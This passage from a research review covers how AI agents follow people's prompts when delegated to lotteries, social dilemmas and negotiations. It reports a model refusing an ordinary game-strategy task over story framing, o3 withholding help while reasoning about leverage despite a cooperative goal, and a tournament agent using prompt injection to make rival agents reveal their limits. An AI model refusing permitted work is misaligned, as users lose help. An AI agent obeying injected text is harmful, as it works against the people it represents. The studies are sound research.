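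Prompts did worst for people whose choices followed no simple rule. One pair offered $3 for certain or an 80% chance of $4, and another offered a 25% chance of $3 or a 20% chance of $4. The second pair divides both chances in the first by four, so under the standard theory of rational choice, anyone who takes the certain $3 should also take the 25% chance of $3. Many people instead take the certain $3 and then the 20% chance of $4. If one of them writes "I like to play it safe", her statement fits her first choice but not her second. Among participants who never showed a pattern of this kind, the two agents did about equally well (78% with choices and 77% with the prompt). Among those who showed it at all four opportunities, the figures were 67% and 61%.

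### Was the writing at fault?

Ellis and Huang attribute the gap to people's difficulty describing their preferences. They first had the agent use each prompt to predict the 13 choices the writer had made just before writing it. The agent got 70% right, even though the writer had been able to look at those choices. Prompts that predicted these choices well also tended to predict the new ones well (correlation 0.43).

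They then kept the same agent but had Claude write the prompt, giving it the same 13 choices and writing instructions that the participant had received. An agent using Claude's prompt matched 80% of the old choices and 73% of the new ones, which was not statistically different from the agent that saw the choices directly. Because the same model made the choices with either prompt, this is the strongest evidence that the problem was how participants wrote their prompts.

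GPT-5.4 reached 74% with Claude's prompts, so their advantage isn't just that Claude understands its own writing. GPT-5.4's own prompts did no better than the participants', so writing a good description seems to be hard for some models too.

The third piece of evidence is weaker. The gap between the two agents tended to be smaller when the participant's prompt was closer in meaning to Claude's, but this similarity accounted for only about 2% of the variation in the gap.

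People may have written poor prompts because they couldn't do better or because they didn't try very hard, and the experiment can't fully separate the two explanations. Their prompts averaged 239 characters, about two sentences, while Claude's averaged 1,546. Better writing could also have helped only a little. A conventional economic model, which described each person by two numbers (one for caution and one for consistency), matched 75% of the new choices, so even good information left about a quarter of them unexplained. Some of those were probably close calls that the same person would make differently on another day.

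Evidence on whether people know their own preferences is mixed. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* compared how important people said each feature of the options was to their choices with the importance their choices implied. The average correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across studies, higher than a sample of decision scientists had predicted. Parents choosing between schools did worse in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*. The average correlation between how important they rated each feature and how much it affected their choices was 0.39, and about 16% of their choices would have been different if they had followed their stated weights. In both cases, though, researchers asked about particular features. Someone facing an empty prompt box must think of the features herself, so she could know her preferences fairly well and still leave out features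 that matter to her.

### Which agent did people trust?

Before seeing the new lotteries, participants decided whether to give an agent their choices or their prompt, and 61% handed over their choices. Most (82%) picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but 36% ended up with the worse one. Nearly half of those who handed over their prompt would have been better served by their choices. People who handed over their prompt also wrote worse prompts, on average, than people who handed over their choices.

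When explaining their decision, 76% of participants mentioned the AI's abilities, and only 49% mentioned their own ability to communicate. People who write poor prompts may therefore blame the model or not notice the problem. If so, letting people choose their interface would do little to help those who most need a different one.

Giving the agent both kinds of information didn't reliably help either. The agent that read the prompt and the agent that saw the choices disagreed on 26% of the new decisions. When given both, Claude followed the prompt in 66% of these cases, while GPT-5.4 followed the choices in 60%. Ellis and Huang suggest that Anthropic trains its models to prioritize a user's stated goal. The overall averages imply that the choices were the better guide in only about 56% of the disagreements.

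### What changes when other people are involved

Nobody seems to have repeated this comparison in a social dilemma, so we can only reason about how it would turn out. The main difference is that a lottery comes with known odds, while in a stag hunt the principal has to guess what her partner will do. With the payoffs used earlier, she should hunt the stag only if she puts the chance of cooperation above 3/4. Suppose she hunts the stag three times with partners she trusts. An agent that sees only those moves may conclude that she always hunts the stag, and leave her hunting alone when it meets a partner she would have distrusted. One clause in a prompt, such as "if you're fairly sure they will too", could prevent this. Prompts did slightly worse than choices for lotteries, but they might do better in a dilemma, because a principal can write down the belief behind a move.

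A person can also leave out how her choices depend on what others do. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), a simple program that based its contributions to a public-goods game on those of others gave 48% of its endowment at the start and 7% at the end, a decline much like that of human groups. If a person who plays this way sums it up as "give about half", she describes her first round accurately but misses the decline that follows. The model might not make up for the omission. When 11 language models played the same game, only one gave less at the end than at the start.

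People may also know what they want but prefer not to write it, as some principals in the cheating experiments seem to have preferred not to spell out a lie. *Alignment Revisited* (2025), which compares the principles that language models state with the choices they make, notes that people asked about their general values often answer with a principle that fits prevailing norms. Writing a prompt encourages the same kind of answer, so someone might write "be fair to the other player" and then defect when she makes the move herself. The instruction can also be more selfish than the choice. "Get as many points as possible" sounds natural in a game, but a person who writes it may hesitate to exploit a stranger when making the move herself.

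Ellis and Huang used lotteries partly to avoid this problem. They point out that when stated and revealed preferences diverge, it is unclear what the principal truly prefers. If a woman writes "be fair" but defects when she plays the game herself, an agent that cooperates for her follows her instruction but doesn't match her behavior. If Claude and GPT-5.4 resolved this conflict as they did with lotteries, then given both her prompt and her past moves, Claude might cooperate for her and GPT-5.4 might defect.

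Past moves are also not always a neutral record. In *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility*, Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2021) used participants' dictator-game choices to train an algorithm that affected later participants, to test whether people choose more or less selfishly when they know this. Ellis and Huang's participants also knew that their first choices would guide an agent. That knowledge hardly matters for lotteries, but in a dilemma people might choose moves to teach the agent how they would like it to behave.

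A better test for a dilemma would therefore record both the moves people make for themselves and the moves they want an agent to make for them in the same new games. Comparing the agent's moves with the ones people wanted from it would show how well the instruction worked, and comparing the two sets of people's answers would show whether they want an agent to play differently than they do. Suppose that in ten new games a principal cooperates in six herself but wants her agent to cooperate in four, and the agent cooperates in exactly those four. Ellis and Huang's measure would give a match of at most 80%, although the agent did everything she wanted.

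### The nearest evidence with social preferences

The closest evidence comes from agents that model a person based on an interview rather than on the person's instructions. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) compares the choices of such agents with those of the people they imitate. A correlation of 1 would mean that the agents perfectly predicted who gives more and who gives less, and 0 would mean that they did no better than chance. The last column shows how well people's choices predicted the choices they made two weeks later.

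| Game | Agent built from an interview | Agent given a persona | Participants themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator game, amount given | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Trust game, amount sent | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Trust game, share returned | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| Public-goods game, contribution | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.46 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, cooperation | 0.08 | −0.01 | 0.31 |

The interviews gave the agents very little information about who would cooperate. This suggests that an assistant may not be able to infer how to play from general knowledge of its user. It is weaker evidence about prompts, because someone writing a prompt knows which game the agent will play and can say what they want in it.

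The last column also matters for testing prompts. If half of the choices are cooperative each time, two sets of choices with a correlation of r agree in a share (1 + r)/2 of cases. People would repeat their own prisoner's dilemma choice only about 66% of the time, and an interview agent would match it 54% of the time. An agent that matched 65% of a principal's choices two weeks later would do about as well as the principal herself. Without a second round of direct play, a researcher might mistake the principal's own inconsistency for a bad prompt.

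Researchers could start with an existing dataset, *Twin-2K-500* (2025), which contains the choices of more than 2,000 people in the trust game and the dictator game, along with the thoughts they wrote down about each. They could give an agent what a person wrote about the trust game and have it predict how much that person gave in the dictator game. Predicting a choice from thoughts about the same game would be too easy, since many people probably just restate what they did. However, these texts are not instructions, and people explaining a choice may make it sound kinder than it was.

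If people struggle mainly with writing instructions from scratch, the agent could ask questions first. In a method Li and colleagues proposed in 2023, a language model asks the user open questions or presents borderline cases. According to the abstract reproduced in DAIR Academy's *Reinforcement Learning*, the answers were often more informative than prompts or labelled examples in three areas, including moral reasoning. Users found the method less effort, and it raised considerations they had not thought of. In a social dilemma, the agent might ask what to do if the counterpart cooperates first, or whether to defect in the last round. Such questions would fill gaps in the principal's instructions, but they could also change what the principal asks for. Someone who would have written "do well for me" may answer differently when asked whether the agent should take advantage of a person who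 trusts her.

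## What does the model do when an instruction is vague or hard to execute?

When a principal leaves something open and the model doesn't ask about it, the model has to decide for itself. To study how models do this, researchers have written the prompts themselves and had models play against one another or against simple programs. These experiments show what a model can do and tends to do, but not what people request, because no principal takes part.

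### Telling a model to maximise its points

The recent models that defected in CoopEval, the benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues, were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash. The older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the public-goods game, where it free-rode in about 80% of its decisions.

These figures show almost perfect compliance with a selfish request, so they don't quite show how recent models behave by default. No principal wrote to the models, but the researchers included the words "Your objective is to maximize your total points" in every prompt. Only a few of the models' explanations, all from Gemini, mentioned trust or the good of the group.

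A principal who writes "get me as many points as you can" should expect the same from a recent model, and she would earn more than with an older one. The prisoner's dilemma in CoopEval gives each player 2 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. If only one player defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. GPT-4o averaged 0.72 points, and the other models averaged between 1.06 and 1.28.

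The same instruction leads to different play when the game changes. Tewolde and colleagues also had pairs of models repeat the prisoner's dilemma, with an 80% chance of another round after each one. The average payoff rose from 1.10 points to 1.77. Each act of cooperation in this game takes 1 point from the player and gives the other 2, so the average payoff is 1 plus the cooperation rate. Cooperation must have risen from about 10% to 77%, although the prompt still told each model to maximise its own points. In a single round of the stag hunt, where both players do best if both hunt the stag, GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o often failed to choose the stag, so the instruction didn't even reliably get the principal the most points.

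A sentence about the counterpart can also change the outcome. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) kept the instruction to maximise points and added that the other agent's reasoning was similar to the model's own by a given percentage. This can make models cooperate in a single round, presumably because a model that predicts its counterpart will make the same decision compares 2 points each for cooperating with 1 point each for defecting. The researchers reworded the sentence so that models would not interpret it as an order to coordinate. A principal who mentions that the other player uses the same chatbot might therefore get a more cooperative agent without asking for one.

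### When nobody states a goal

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately gave the agents no goal in their prompts. Groups of seven agents played 15 rounds of a public-goods game, and in each round every agent chose whether to join a group whose members could reward and punish one another. GPT-4o contributed 13.7 of its 20 tokens on average and never free-rode. OpenAI's models trained to reason at length before answering were mostly less generous. o1-mini free-rode 69% of the time and o1-preview 51%, though the o1-preview figure comes from a single run.

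In one explanation, o1-mini wrote that giving nothing "allows me to maximize my own payoff". Nobody had told it to maximise anything, so it apparently treated earning the most as the point of the game. If a principal gives such a model no goal, it may play much as it would if asked to earn as many points as possible.

GPT-4o free-rode in about 80% of cases in CoopEval but in none in this experiment. The stated goal may explain the difference, but so may the repeated rounds and the possibility of punishment. The payoffs don't explain it, because a token put in the pot returned less to its giver here (about 0.23 when all seven agents shared one pot) than in CoopEval (0.5).

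Early studies suggested that models were cooperative by default. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the models in these studies as surprisingly cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma and easy to influence with extra information in the prompt. A larger comparison shows no general trend toward selfishness since then, although the results for o1-mini and CoopEval might suggest one.

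In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers. The prompt gave the rules, the payoffs and the moves so far, and the model then chose a move. Most games had a known length of ten rounds. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's small models became less cooperative from one generation to the next, while Google's became more cooperative.

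In the invented example of a single prisoner's dilemma, the clear instructions contribute 39.75 percentage points to the cooperation rate. The remaining 25% of instructions are vague, and they add a quarter of the model's default cooperation rate. The table uses the rates that Affonso measured as the default.

| Model | Cooperation without a stated goal | Total cooperation in the example |
|---|---|---|
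| GPT-4o Mini | 50.3% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6.3% | 41.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 40.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.4% | 51.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% | 54.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 57.6% |

People's instructions are identical in every row of this example. If a company replaced GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini, cooperation among its customers would fall by 11 percentage points, and replacing Gemini 2.0 Flash with Gemini 3 Flash would raise it by 12.

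The rates come from games of several rounds, but the example has only one. The last of ten rounds is a closer match because nobody can respond to a defection in it. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time in that round, while Gemini 3 Pro, which had stayed above 54% until then, dropped to zero. With these two figures, the totals in the example are 54% and just under 40%. The last round still differs from a single-round game because the players have already played nine rounds together.

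A model's cooperation rate also depends on its opponents. Affonso had the larger models play only against fixed programs, such as tit for tat, and only once per pairing, whereas the smaller models also played one another. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after the other player had cooperated and 4.5% after a defection. Against opponents who cooperated half the time, those figures imply a rate of about 49% instead of 71.5%. Different opponents may therefore explain part of the gap between the top and bottom of the table, but they can't explain GPT-5 Nano's low rate, because it cooperated only 2.1% of the time even after the other player had cooperated.

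Affonso also overstates one change between model generations, writing that a company moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get a model that defects 33 times as often. Defection nearly doubles between those two models, from 49.7% to 93.7%, while cooperation falls eightfold. The 33-fold change is the fall in cooperation from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Nano.

Some models behave very differently from one experiment to the next, so researchers can't assume that a model has a fixed level of cooperativeness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 defected almost every time in the single rounds of CoopEval but cooperated at least 69% of the time in Affonso's games. Llama 3.3 70B gave 18.7 of 20 tokens in the public-goods game with punishment, more than any other model, but in Affonso's games it cooperated 14% of the time after the other player had cooperated and 22% after a defection. To find a model's default for a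 particular delegation experiment, researchers need to run it in the same game with an empty or neutral instruction.

A model's choice can also depend on details that should not matter, such as the order in which the prompt lists the moves. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* tested twelve models and found that reversing this order lowered one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. Changes in presentation alone shifted behaviour in only 8 of 71 comparisons, while changes in content, such as a self-interested persona or a moral description of the moves, did so in 56 of 111. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that every model had a measurable default attitude to risk, but that this attitude changed with the way the options were presented. Experimenters can randomise the order of the moves, as Affonso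 did, which balances its effect on the average but does not help an individual principal whose agent saw "defect" first.

How researchers sort the vague instructions also affects the result. "Do well for me" is vague about the move but hints at a goal, and the CoopEval results suggest that recent models would treat it as a reason to defect. Vague instructions make up 25% of all instructions in the example. Suppose that 15 of those 25 percentage points are of this kind and lead to defection, while the other 10 give no hint of a goal. With Claude Opus 4.6, total cooperation then falls from 57.6% to 46.9%, below the 50% in direct play.

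### One word as an instruction

Many principals will probably tell their agent what attitude to take and let it choose the moves. In an early test of this, Phelps and Russell told GPT-3.5 to be cooperative, altruistic, competitive or selfish. Tewolde and colleagues regard such prompts as an unreliable way to make models cooperate, since they work only if users want cooperation. But a delegation experiment needs that dependence on the user, because the agent is supposed to act differently for different principals.

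*Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* examined how much of an attitude remains after a model turns it into a complete strategy. ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a prisoner's dilemma of 1,000 rounds, 25 for each attitude. ChatGPT-4o then converted them into programs, which played one another. The table shows how often the programs based on ChatGPT-4o's strategies cooperated.

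| Attitude in the prompt | Against aggressive | Against cooperative | Against neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 30% | 26% | 28% |
| Cooperative | 37% | 100% | 99% |
| Neutral | 42% | 99% | 99% |

The strategies clearly reflected the attitude in the instruction, but the "neutral" ones were almost the same as the "cooperative" ones. Both usually started by cooperating and then roughly copied the other player. So in a long repeated game, these two models cooperated by default with anyone who did the same.

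A principal who wanted to earn as much as possible would also have done better to ask for cooperation than for aggression. Against cooperative strategies, ChatGPT-4o's aggressive strategies averaged 2.09 points a round, while two cooperative strategies playing each other earned 3 points each. Aggression did serve a principal who wanted to beat the other player, since the cooperative opponents averaged only 1.55 points.

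The attitude weakened when the researchers had the model criticise and rewrite its own strategy. After revision, ChatGPT-4o's aggressive strategies earned 2.57 points against cooperative ones, which earned 2.53. Both sides can score this well only if they cooperate much of the time. Revision probably made the strategies better at earning points but less faithful to the word "aggressive". A model that reasons at length about a one-word instruction might revise its strategy in the same way without being asked.

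Claude 3.5 Sonnet often refused to write an aggressive strategy for one game. The researchers had disguised some of the games as stories, and this one was about academics who could share their findings with a colleague or hide them. The refusals stopped when the researchers moved the story from academic science to commercial engineering. The payoffs were the same, so the refusals depended on how the story portrayed defection. Most laboratory games give the moves neutral labels, so a model has little reason to refuse.

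In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models, larger groups and 9,216 strategies. Each prompt contained one of eight words. Four, such as "altruistic" and "prosocial", were meant to favour the group, and four, such as "selfish" and "opportunistic", were meant to favour the agent itself. The model that wrote each strategy also turned it into code. The games were a public-goods game, a collective-risk dilemma in which at least half the group must contribute, and a game with a shared resource, such as a forest, that players can use up. Each table cell gives the cooperation rate for group-minded words first and for selfish words second.

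| Model | Public goods | Collective risk | Shared resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68%, 8% | 79%, 19% | 51%, 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 39%, 14% | 70%, 22% | 33%, 12% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 67%, 9% | 91%, 24% | 67%, 15% |

Every model's strategies shifted in the direction the word implied, but the gap between the two attitudes ranged from 21 to 67 percentage points. In the public-goods game, a typical group-minded strategy from Gemini resembled a rule to cooperate only if all three other players had cooperated in the previous round. Strategies from Claude and GPT were closer to a rule that requires just one cooperator. An agent told to be "altruistic" could therefore stop cooperating after a single defection or tolerate more, depending on which company made the model.

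These percentages mostly reflect the last round, because Willis and colleagues ran every program against every possible history of a seven-round game and counted all histories equally. Many more histories are possible before the last round than before earlier ones, so the last round makes up three quarters of the score. A strategy that always cooperated for six rounds and then defected would score only 25%. Gemini's selfish strategies scored 14% in the public-goods game, close to the other models' 8% and 9%, but they cooperated far more than the others in every round except the last. Groups made up entirely of Gemini's selfish strategies still did well, while groups made up entirely of GPT's came close to the worst possible outcome.

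A model can also follow an instruction without achieving its purpose. In the collective-risk game with four players, each player receives 2 points if at least two contribute, and anyone who doesn't contribute keeps 1 point more. The group therefore earns 10 points if exactly two contribute, but only 8 if all four do. GPT's group-minded strategies cooperated 91% of the time, so they followed the instruction but often contributed more than the group needed. In the shared-resource game, the resource is permanently destroyed if everyone defects in the first round, so a sensible selfish strategy sometimes holds back. Scoring each act of restraint as a failure to be selfish would underestimate compliance.

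Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who copied the model and attitude chosen by others who earned more. In groups of four playing the public-goods game, 40% of users ended up with group-minded agents, and the groups reached 65% of the possible gain in welfare. In groups of 64, the figures were 11% and 4%. The copying rule is an assumption, and no people took part, so the results don't forecast what users will ask for. But they suggest that if people learn from their earnings what to ask for, requests for cooperation will last longer in small groups.

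Some models fail to cooperate even when the goal is clearly shared. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) gave agents a cooperative objective and a task in which they lost nothing by helping. But OpenAI's o3 withheld help and wrote about "leverage" and its "bargaining position" in its private reasoning. GPT-4.1-mini almost never withheld help on purpose, but it still did badly because it was not good enough at the task. A researcher who saw only the results would have counted both as failures to cooperate.

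An agent can also cooperate too readily. According to *SODE* (2026), models trained mainly to follow instructions often cooperate in ways that others can easily exploit, while reasoning models tend to pursue short-term gains that make cooperation unstable. Asking an instruction-following model to "be cooperative" may therefore expose the user to exploitation, and the same request may not work on a reasoning model.

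### Why "cooperate 70% of the time" is harder than "always cooperate"

An exact instruction needs no interpretation, but it may still be hard to carry out. Unlike "Always cooperate", the instruction "Cooperate with a probability of 70%" doesn't specify a single move. To follow it, the agent has to choose at random, so that it defects in about three of ten identical situations. A model that picks the single answer that best fits the instruction will cooperate every time, because cooperation is the more likely move.

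*Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) found that models told to choose between two options with stated probabilities almost always choose the likelier one. Foster told six models to choose one letter with a given probability and otherwise another, using a fresh conversation for each decision. The nine probabilities tested ranged from 1% to 99% and included two thirds and three quarters, but not 70%. When the models reasoned before answering, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash picked the likelier letter every time the probabilities were unequal. GPT-6 Luna picked the less likely letter in 6 of 960 replies, when following the instructions would have produced about 166. Three smaller models run on local hardware behaved in nearly the same way.

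The task had no counterpart and no payoffs, so a model might act differently in a real dilemma. If it acts the same way, both players' earnings will change. Suppose the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0 and the counterpart cooperates half the time. If a principal asks for 70% cooperation and the agent always cooperates, she earns 1.5 points on average instead of 1.95, and the counterpart earns 4 instead of 2.95. If she asks for 30% and the agent never cooperates, she earns 3 points instead of 2.55, and the counterpart earns 0.5 instead of 1.55.

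The group's overall cooperation rate can look nearly right even when no agent does what its principal asked. If 60 of 100 principals ask for 70% cooperation and 40 ask for 30%, the average request is 54%. If the first 60 agents always cooperate and the other 40 never do, the actual rate is 60%, only six percentage points higher.

The failure is also hard to detect in a single agent, because one move can't show whether the agent is following an instruction to cooperate 70% of the time. With five runs per instruction, as in the die task, an agent that followed the 70% instruction perfectly would still have a 17% chance of cooperating in every run. With ten runs, the chance falls to 3%, so researchers who expect such instructions need more runs.

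Showing the models their earlier choices only partly helped. In sequences of ten decisions, two of the smaller models treated the probability as a quota. Told to choose a letter with a probability of one third, Gemma 4 chose it exactly three times in 44 of 48 sequences, while random choice would produce that count in about 12. The models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google kept choosing the more likely letter almost every time. Some principals may want a quota when they write "70% of the time" for a game of ten rounds. But a counterpart who knows about the quota and has seen seven acts of cooperation can be sure that every remaining move will be a defection.

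Reasoning doesn't solve the problem. Foster also had the models play matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ, so a predictable player loses. Foster read replies from three of the models, which worked out the right probabilities but then settled on one move anyway. In one reply, Gemma 4 wrote that it ought to be flipping a coin, then continued, "But since I have to pick one".

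In social dilemmas, this matters most when two agents run on the same model. Suppose two principals in the snowdrift game each tell their agent to dig with a probability of one third. If the agents randomised as instructed, each principal would earn 1.67 points on average with the payoffs used earlier. If both agents treat one third as never, neither digs and both principals earn nothing.

When Foster gave the models a tool that returns a random number, all six followed the stated probabilities closely. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the average error fell from 16.8 percentage points to 2.1, about what chance alone would produce. In matching pennies, where the instructions didn't mention probabilities, several models often left the tool unused, so access to it helps most when the principal has already specified the probabilities she wants. Tewolde and colleagues instead let each model state a probability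 for every move, then drew the move themselves. A delegation experiment could do the same, so that a move the principal wanted played 70% of the time would have a 70% chance of being drawn, whichever model she used.

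## Do written instructions still govern the agent in a long negotiation?

An agent in a single prisoner's dilemma reads its instruction and makes one move, but in a negotiation it may send a dozen messages. Before each message, the model reads everything both sides have written so far, so the principal's few sentences make up a shrinking share of the text it responds to. Bargaining is also one of the few settings in which hundreds of people have written prompts for agents that then played against other people's agents.

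### What bargaining shares with a social dilemma

Suppose a seller can get $18,000 for her car elsewhere, and a buyer would have to pay $22,000 for a similar one. Both gain at any price in between, and their gains add up to $4,000. Each can tell an agent either to be flexible or to insist on $3,000 of the $4,000. If both agents are flexible, each side gains $2,000. If only one is firm, its side gains $3,000 and the other gains $1,000. If both are firm, there is no deal and neither side gains. These payoffs have the same structure as the snowdrift game, in which two drivers are blocked by snow and each benefits from leaving the shoveling to the other only if the other does it.

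A negotiation over several issues can also contain a prisoner's dilemma. For example, a job candidate might value working from home at 80 points and her preferred start date at 20, while the recruiter has the opposite priorities. If both say what matters to them, each concedes the issue they care less about and gets 80 points. If both pretend to care equally about everything, they split each issue evenly and get 50 each. If only the candidate pretends, she gets to work from home and half of what she wants on the date, for a total of 90, and the recruiter gets 40. Each person earns more by pretending, whatever the other does, but both do better if they are both honest than if they both pretend.

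Unlike players in most dilemma experiments, negotiating agents talk. They can promise, bluff or flatter, and an instruction has to shape all of this instead of one choice between two moves. A friendly instruction is also less risky in bargaining than in a prisoner's dilemma, because a negotiator can turn down any deal that is worse than none, while a player who cooperates with a defector can't escape the loss.

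### The same goal in different words

Imas, Lee and Misra's *Agentic Interactions* used the car sale described above, with a 2020 Toyota Camry. Participants wrote one "strategic playbook" for an agent buying the car and another for an agent selling it. They could run as many simulated negotiations as they liked before submitting their final versions. Their bonus was their average gain in the two roles divided by 1,000, so someone whose agents always split the $4,000 evenly earned $2. Other participants bargained with each other directly over the same car.

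eLLMo, a company that sells simulated customers, reports in *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets* that the sample consisted of 299 people who wrote prompts and 304 who bargained directly, and that each negotiation in the tournament could last up to 12 rounds.

Imas and colleagues told everyone to gain as much as possible, so their experiment shows how much the wording matters when everybody wants the same thing, not what people would request if left to themselves. The model's own randomness would make the agents' results vary even if the wording made no difference, but Bronevetsky (2026) reports in *Agentic Interactions*, his notes on a talk by Imas, that 73% of the variation in outcomes depended on who wrote the prompts. Imas and colleagues could account for 63% of it using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what a text means.

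The agents knew nothing about their principals beyond the prompts, but the principals' traits still predicted the results. Demographics, behaviour in economic games and negotiating experience were the best predictors, and personality mattered too. Together, the measured traits explained about 17% of the variation in results. Women who sold without an agent did worse than men who did the same, but according to eLLMo, agents selling for women did better than those selling for men.

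Imas and colleagues use the term "machine fluency" for the ability to make an agent pursue one's goal. eLLMo overstates the role of this ability by attributing to it the 83% of variation that the measured traits leave unexplained. If 73% of the variation depended on the people and their measured traits explained 17%, this unmeasured skill could account for at most 56%.

*Agentic Interactions* (2026) reports that outcomes varied, if anything, more than in direct bargaining. eLLMo puts the variance 16.5% higher. Even splits made up about 35% of deals between people but about 14% of deals between agents. People who bargain in person can settle on half without having planned to, whereas an agent instructed only on how to win may never propose it. The examples participants saw before writing their instructions may have contributed by leading them to concentrate on tactics. Bronevetsky's notes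 describe the good examples as rich descriptions of a strategy and the bad ones as little more than price limits.

The wording of a prompt can therefore govern an agent through a dozen rounds. But the effect was not always what the writer intended, since people who all wanted the largest possible gain ended up with very different gains. As with the prompts for choosing lotteries, an agent may faithfully follow a prompt that works against its writer's interests.

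### Warm and dominant prompts

In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) ran a contest modelled on Axelrod's tournament. An early version of their paper covers 253 entrants and about 120,000 negotiations, and MIT Sloan reports more than 180,000 negotiations for the published version. Entrants practised on the sale of a used lamp and then on a rental agreement. Their agents then negotiated with one another over a tenancy, a job offer and the price of a chair. The researchers ran all the agents on GPT-4o-mini because it had followed prompts more faithfully than other OpenAI models in pilot tests.

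The organisers scored agents on their own gain, the joint gain, the impression they left on the counterpart, and speed. As in the NeurIPS competition, this scoring gave even selfish entrants a reason to be friendly, so the prompts are better evidence of the effects of friendly or forceful instructions than of what people wanted.

GPT-4.5 rated every prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and sympathy) and for dominance (assertiveness and competitive tactics). Vaccaro and colleagues related these ratings to the results. The table shows their findings for the tenancy and the job offer, where the two sides could trade concessions.

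| | Warmer prompts | More dominant prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Deals reached | More | No clear difference |
| Own gain, all negotiations | Higher | No clear difference |
| Own gain when there was a deal | Lower | Higher |
| Joint gain, all negotiations | Higher | No clear difference |
| Joint gain when there was a deal | No clear difference | Lower |

Warm agents earned more overall because they reached more deals, although they gave more away in each. Suppose a warm agent closes 90% of its negotiations and gains 45 points per deal, while a cold one closes 70% and gains 55. The warm agent averages 40.5 points per negotiation and the cold one 38.5. This advantage would disappear in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, where there is no deal to lose. Entrants chose their own tone, so the warm prompts may also have been better in other respects.

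The transcripts still showed the manner that the prompts requested. The warmer a prompt was, the more often its agent expressed gratitude (correlation 0.67). Dominant prompts led to more direct questions, but this correlation was weaker (0.31).

Some agents stopped serving their principals because of something the counterpart wrote. One entrant used prompt injection, placing commands in a message so that the model reading it would obey them. The opposing agents obeyed and revealed what they were willing to offer, though their principals presumably had not wanted them to. The entrant's agent then replied to any worse offer with "how am I supposed to do that?" It claimed more value than any other agent, but ranked in the bottom 4% for the impression it left.

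The best prompt overall instructed its agent to analyse both sides' priorities, set a walk-away price, and compare strategies before starting. It also included safeguards to keep counterparts from extracting this plan. The agent reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and did better than about 99% of the field on joint gain and 93% on its own gain. Instructions for negotiating with strangers may therefore need to include such safeguards as well as what the principal wants.

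### Tough instructions in an office market

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) comes closer to showing what people ask for when nobody sets their goal. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees in San Francisco, each for less than ten minutes, about what they wanted to sell and buy and how they wanted their agents to behave. The researchers used the answers to write each agent's instructions. Every employee had $100 to spend. The agents then advertised and haggled in a company chat without consulting anyone. In the run whose deals the employees carried out with real goods, the agents agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

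The employees' requests differed widely. Mark wanted his agent to be nice because he was trading with coworkers. Brian wanted his to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Rowan asked for the style of an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and his agent was still describing itself tipping its hat and wiping away tears as it haggled over a folding bike.

Anthropic used Claude to identify, from the interviews, the people who had asked for aggressive bargaining. Sellers in this group were about five percentage points more likely to sell their items, and the items that sold went for roughly $6 more. But these sellers had also stated asking prices about $26 higher, and after Anthropic adjusted for this, the price difference shrank to about $1. Buyers who had asked for aggressive bargaining paid 56 cents more than other buyers. None of these effects was statistically significant after the adjustment.

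Tough instructions may still have had an effect that the study was too small to detect. Based on a calculation from Anthropic's p-value, the data are compatible with an aggressive buyer paying anything from about $3 less per item to about $4 more. A $3 saving would be large in a market where the median price was $12. Participants also had reasons to be pleasant to one another, so an agent may have interpreted "aggressive" mildly.

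The choice of model made a clearer difference than the written instructions. Anthropic secretly ran the market three more times, and in two of these runs each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. Opus completed about two more deals per person than Haiku. It sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and paid $2.45 less when buying. Between the same buyer and seller, a broken bike went for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

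The people with the weaker agent, Haiku, mostly didn't notice the disadvantage and rated their deals as fair as those made by Opus. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku had bought and sold for them. A person who is content with their agent may therefore have got much less than they could have.

Anthropic notes that its results are somewhat at odds with those of Imas and colleagues, who found that the prompt mattered greatly and the model hardly at all. But Imas and colleagues related the results to everything in a long playbook that its writer could test, whereas Anthropic looked at one attitude mentioned in a short interview. The studies may also have compared models differently. In Anthropic's study, the average price was $24.18 when Opus sold to Haiku and $18.63 when it sold to another Opus. If Imas and colleagues gave both sides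 a new model at once, the better model's advantages could have cancelled out.

### When the principal stays in the conversation

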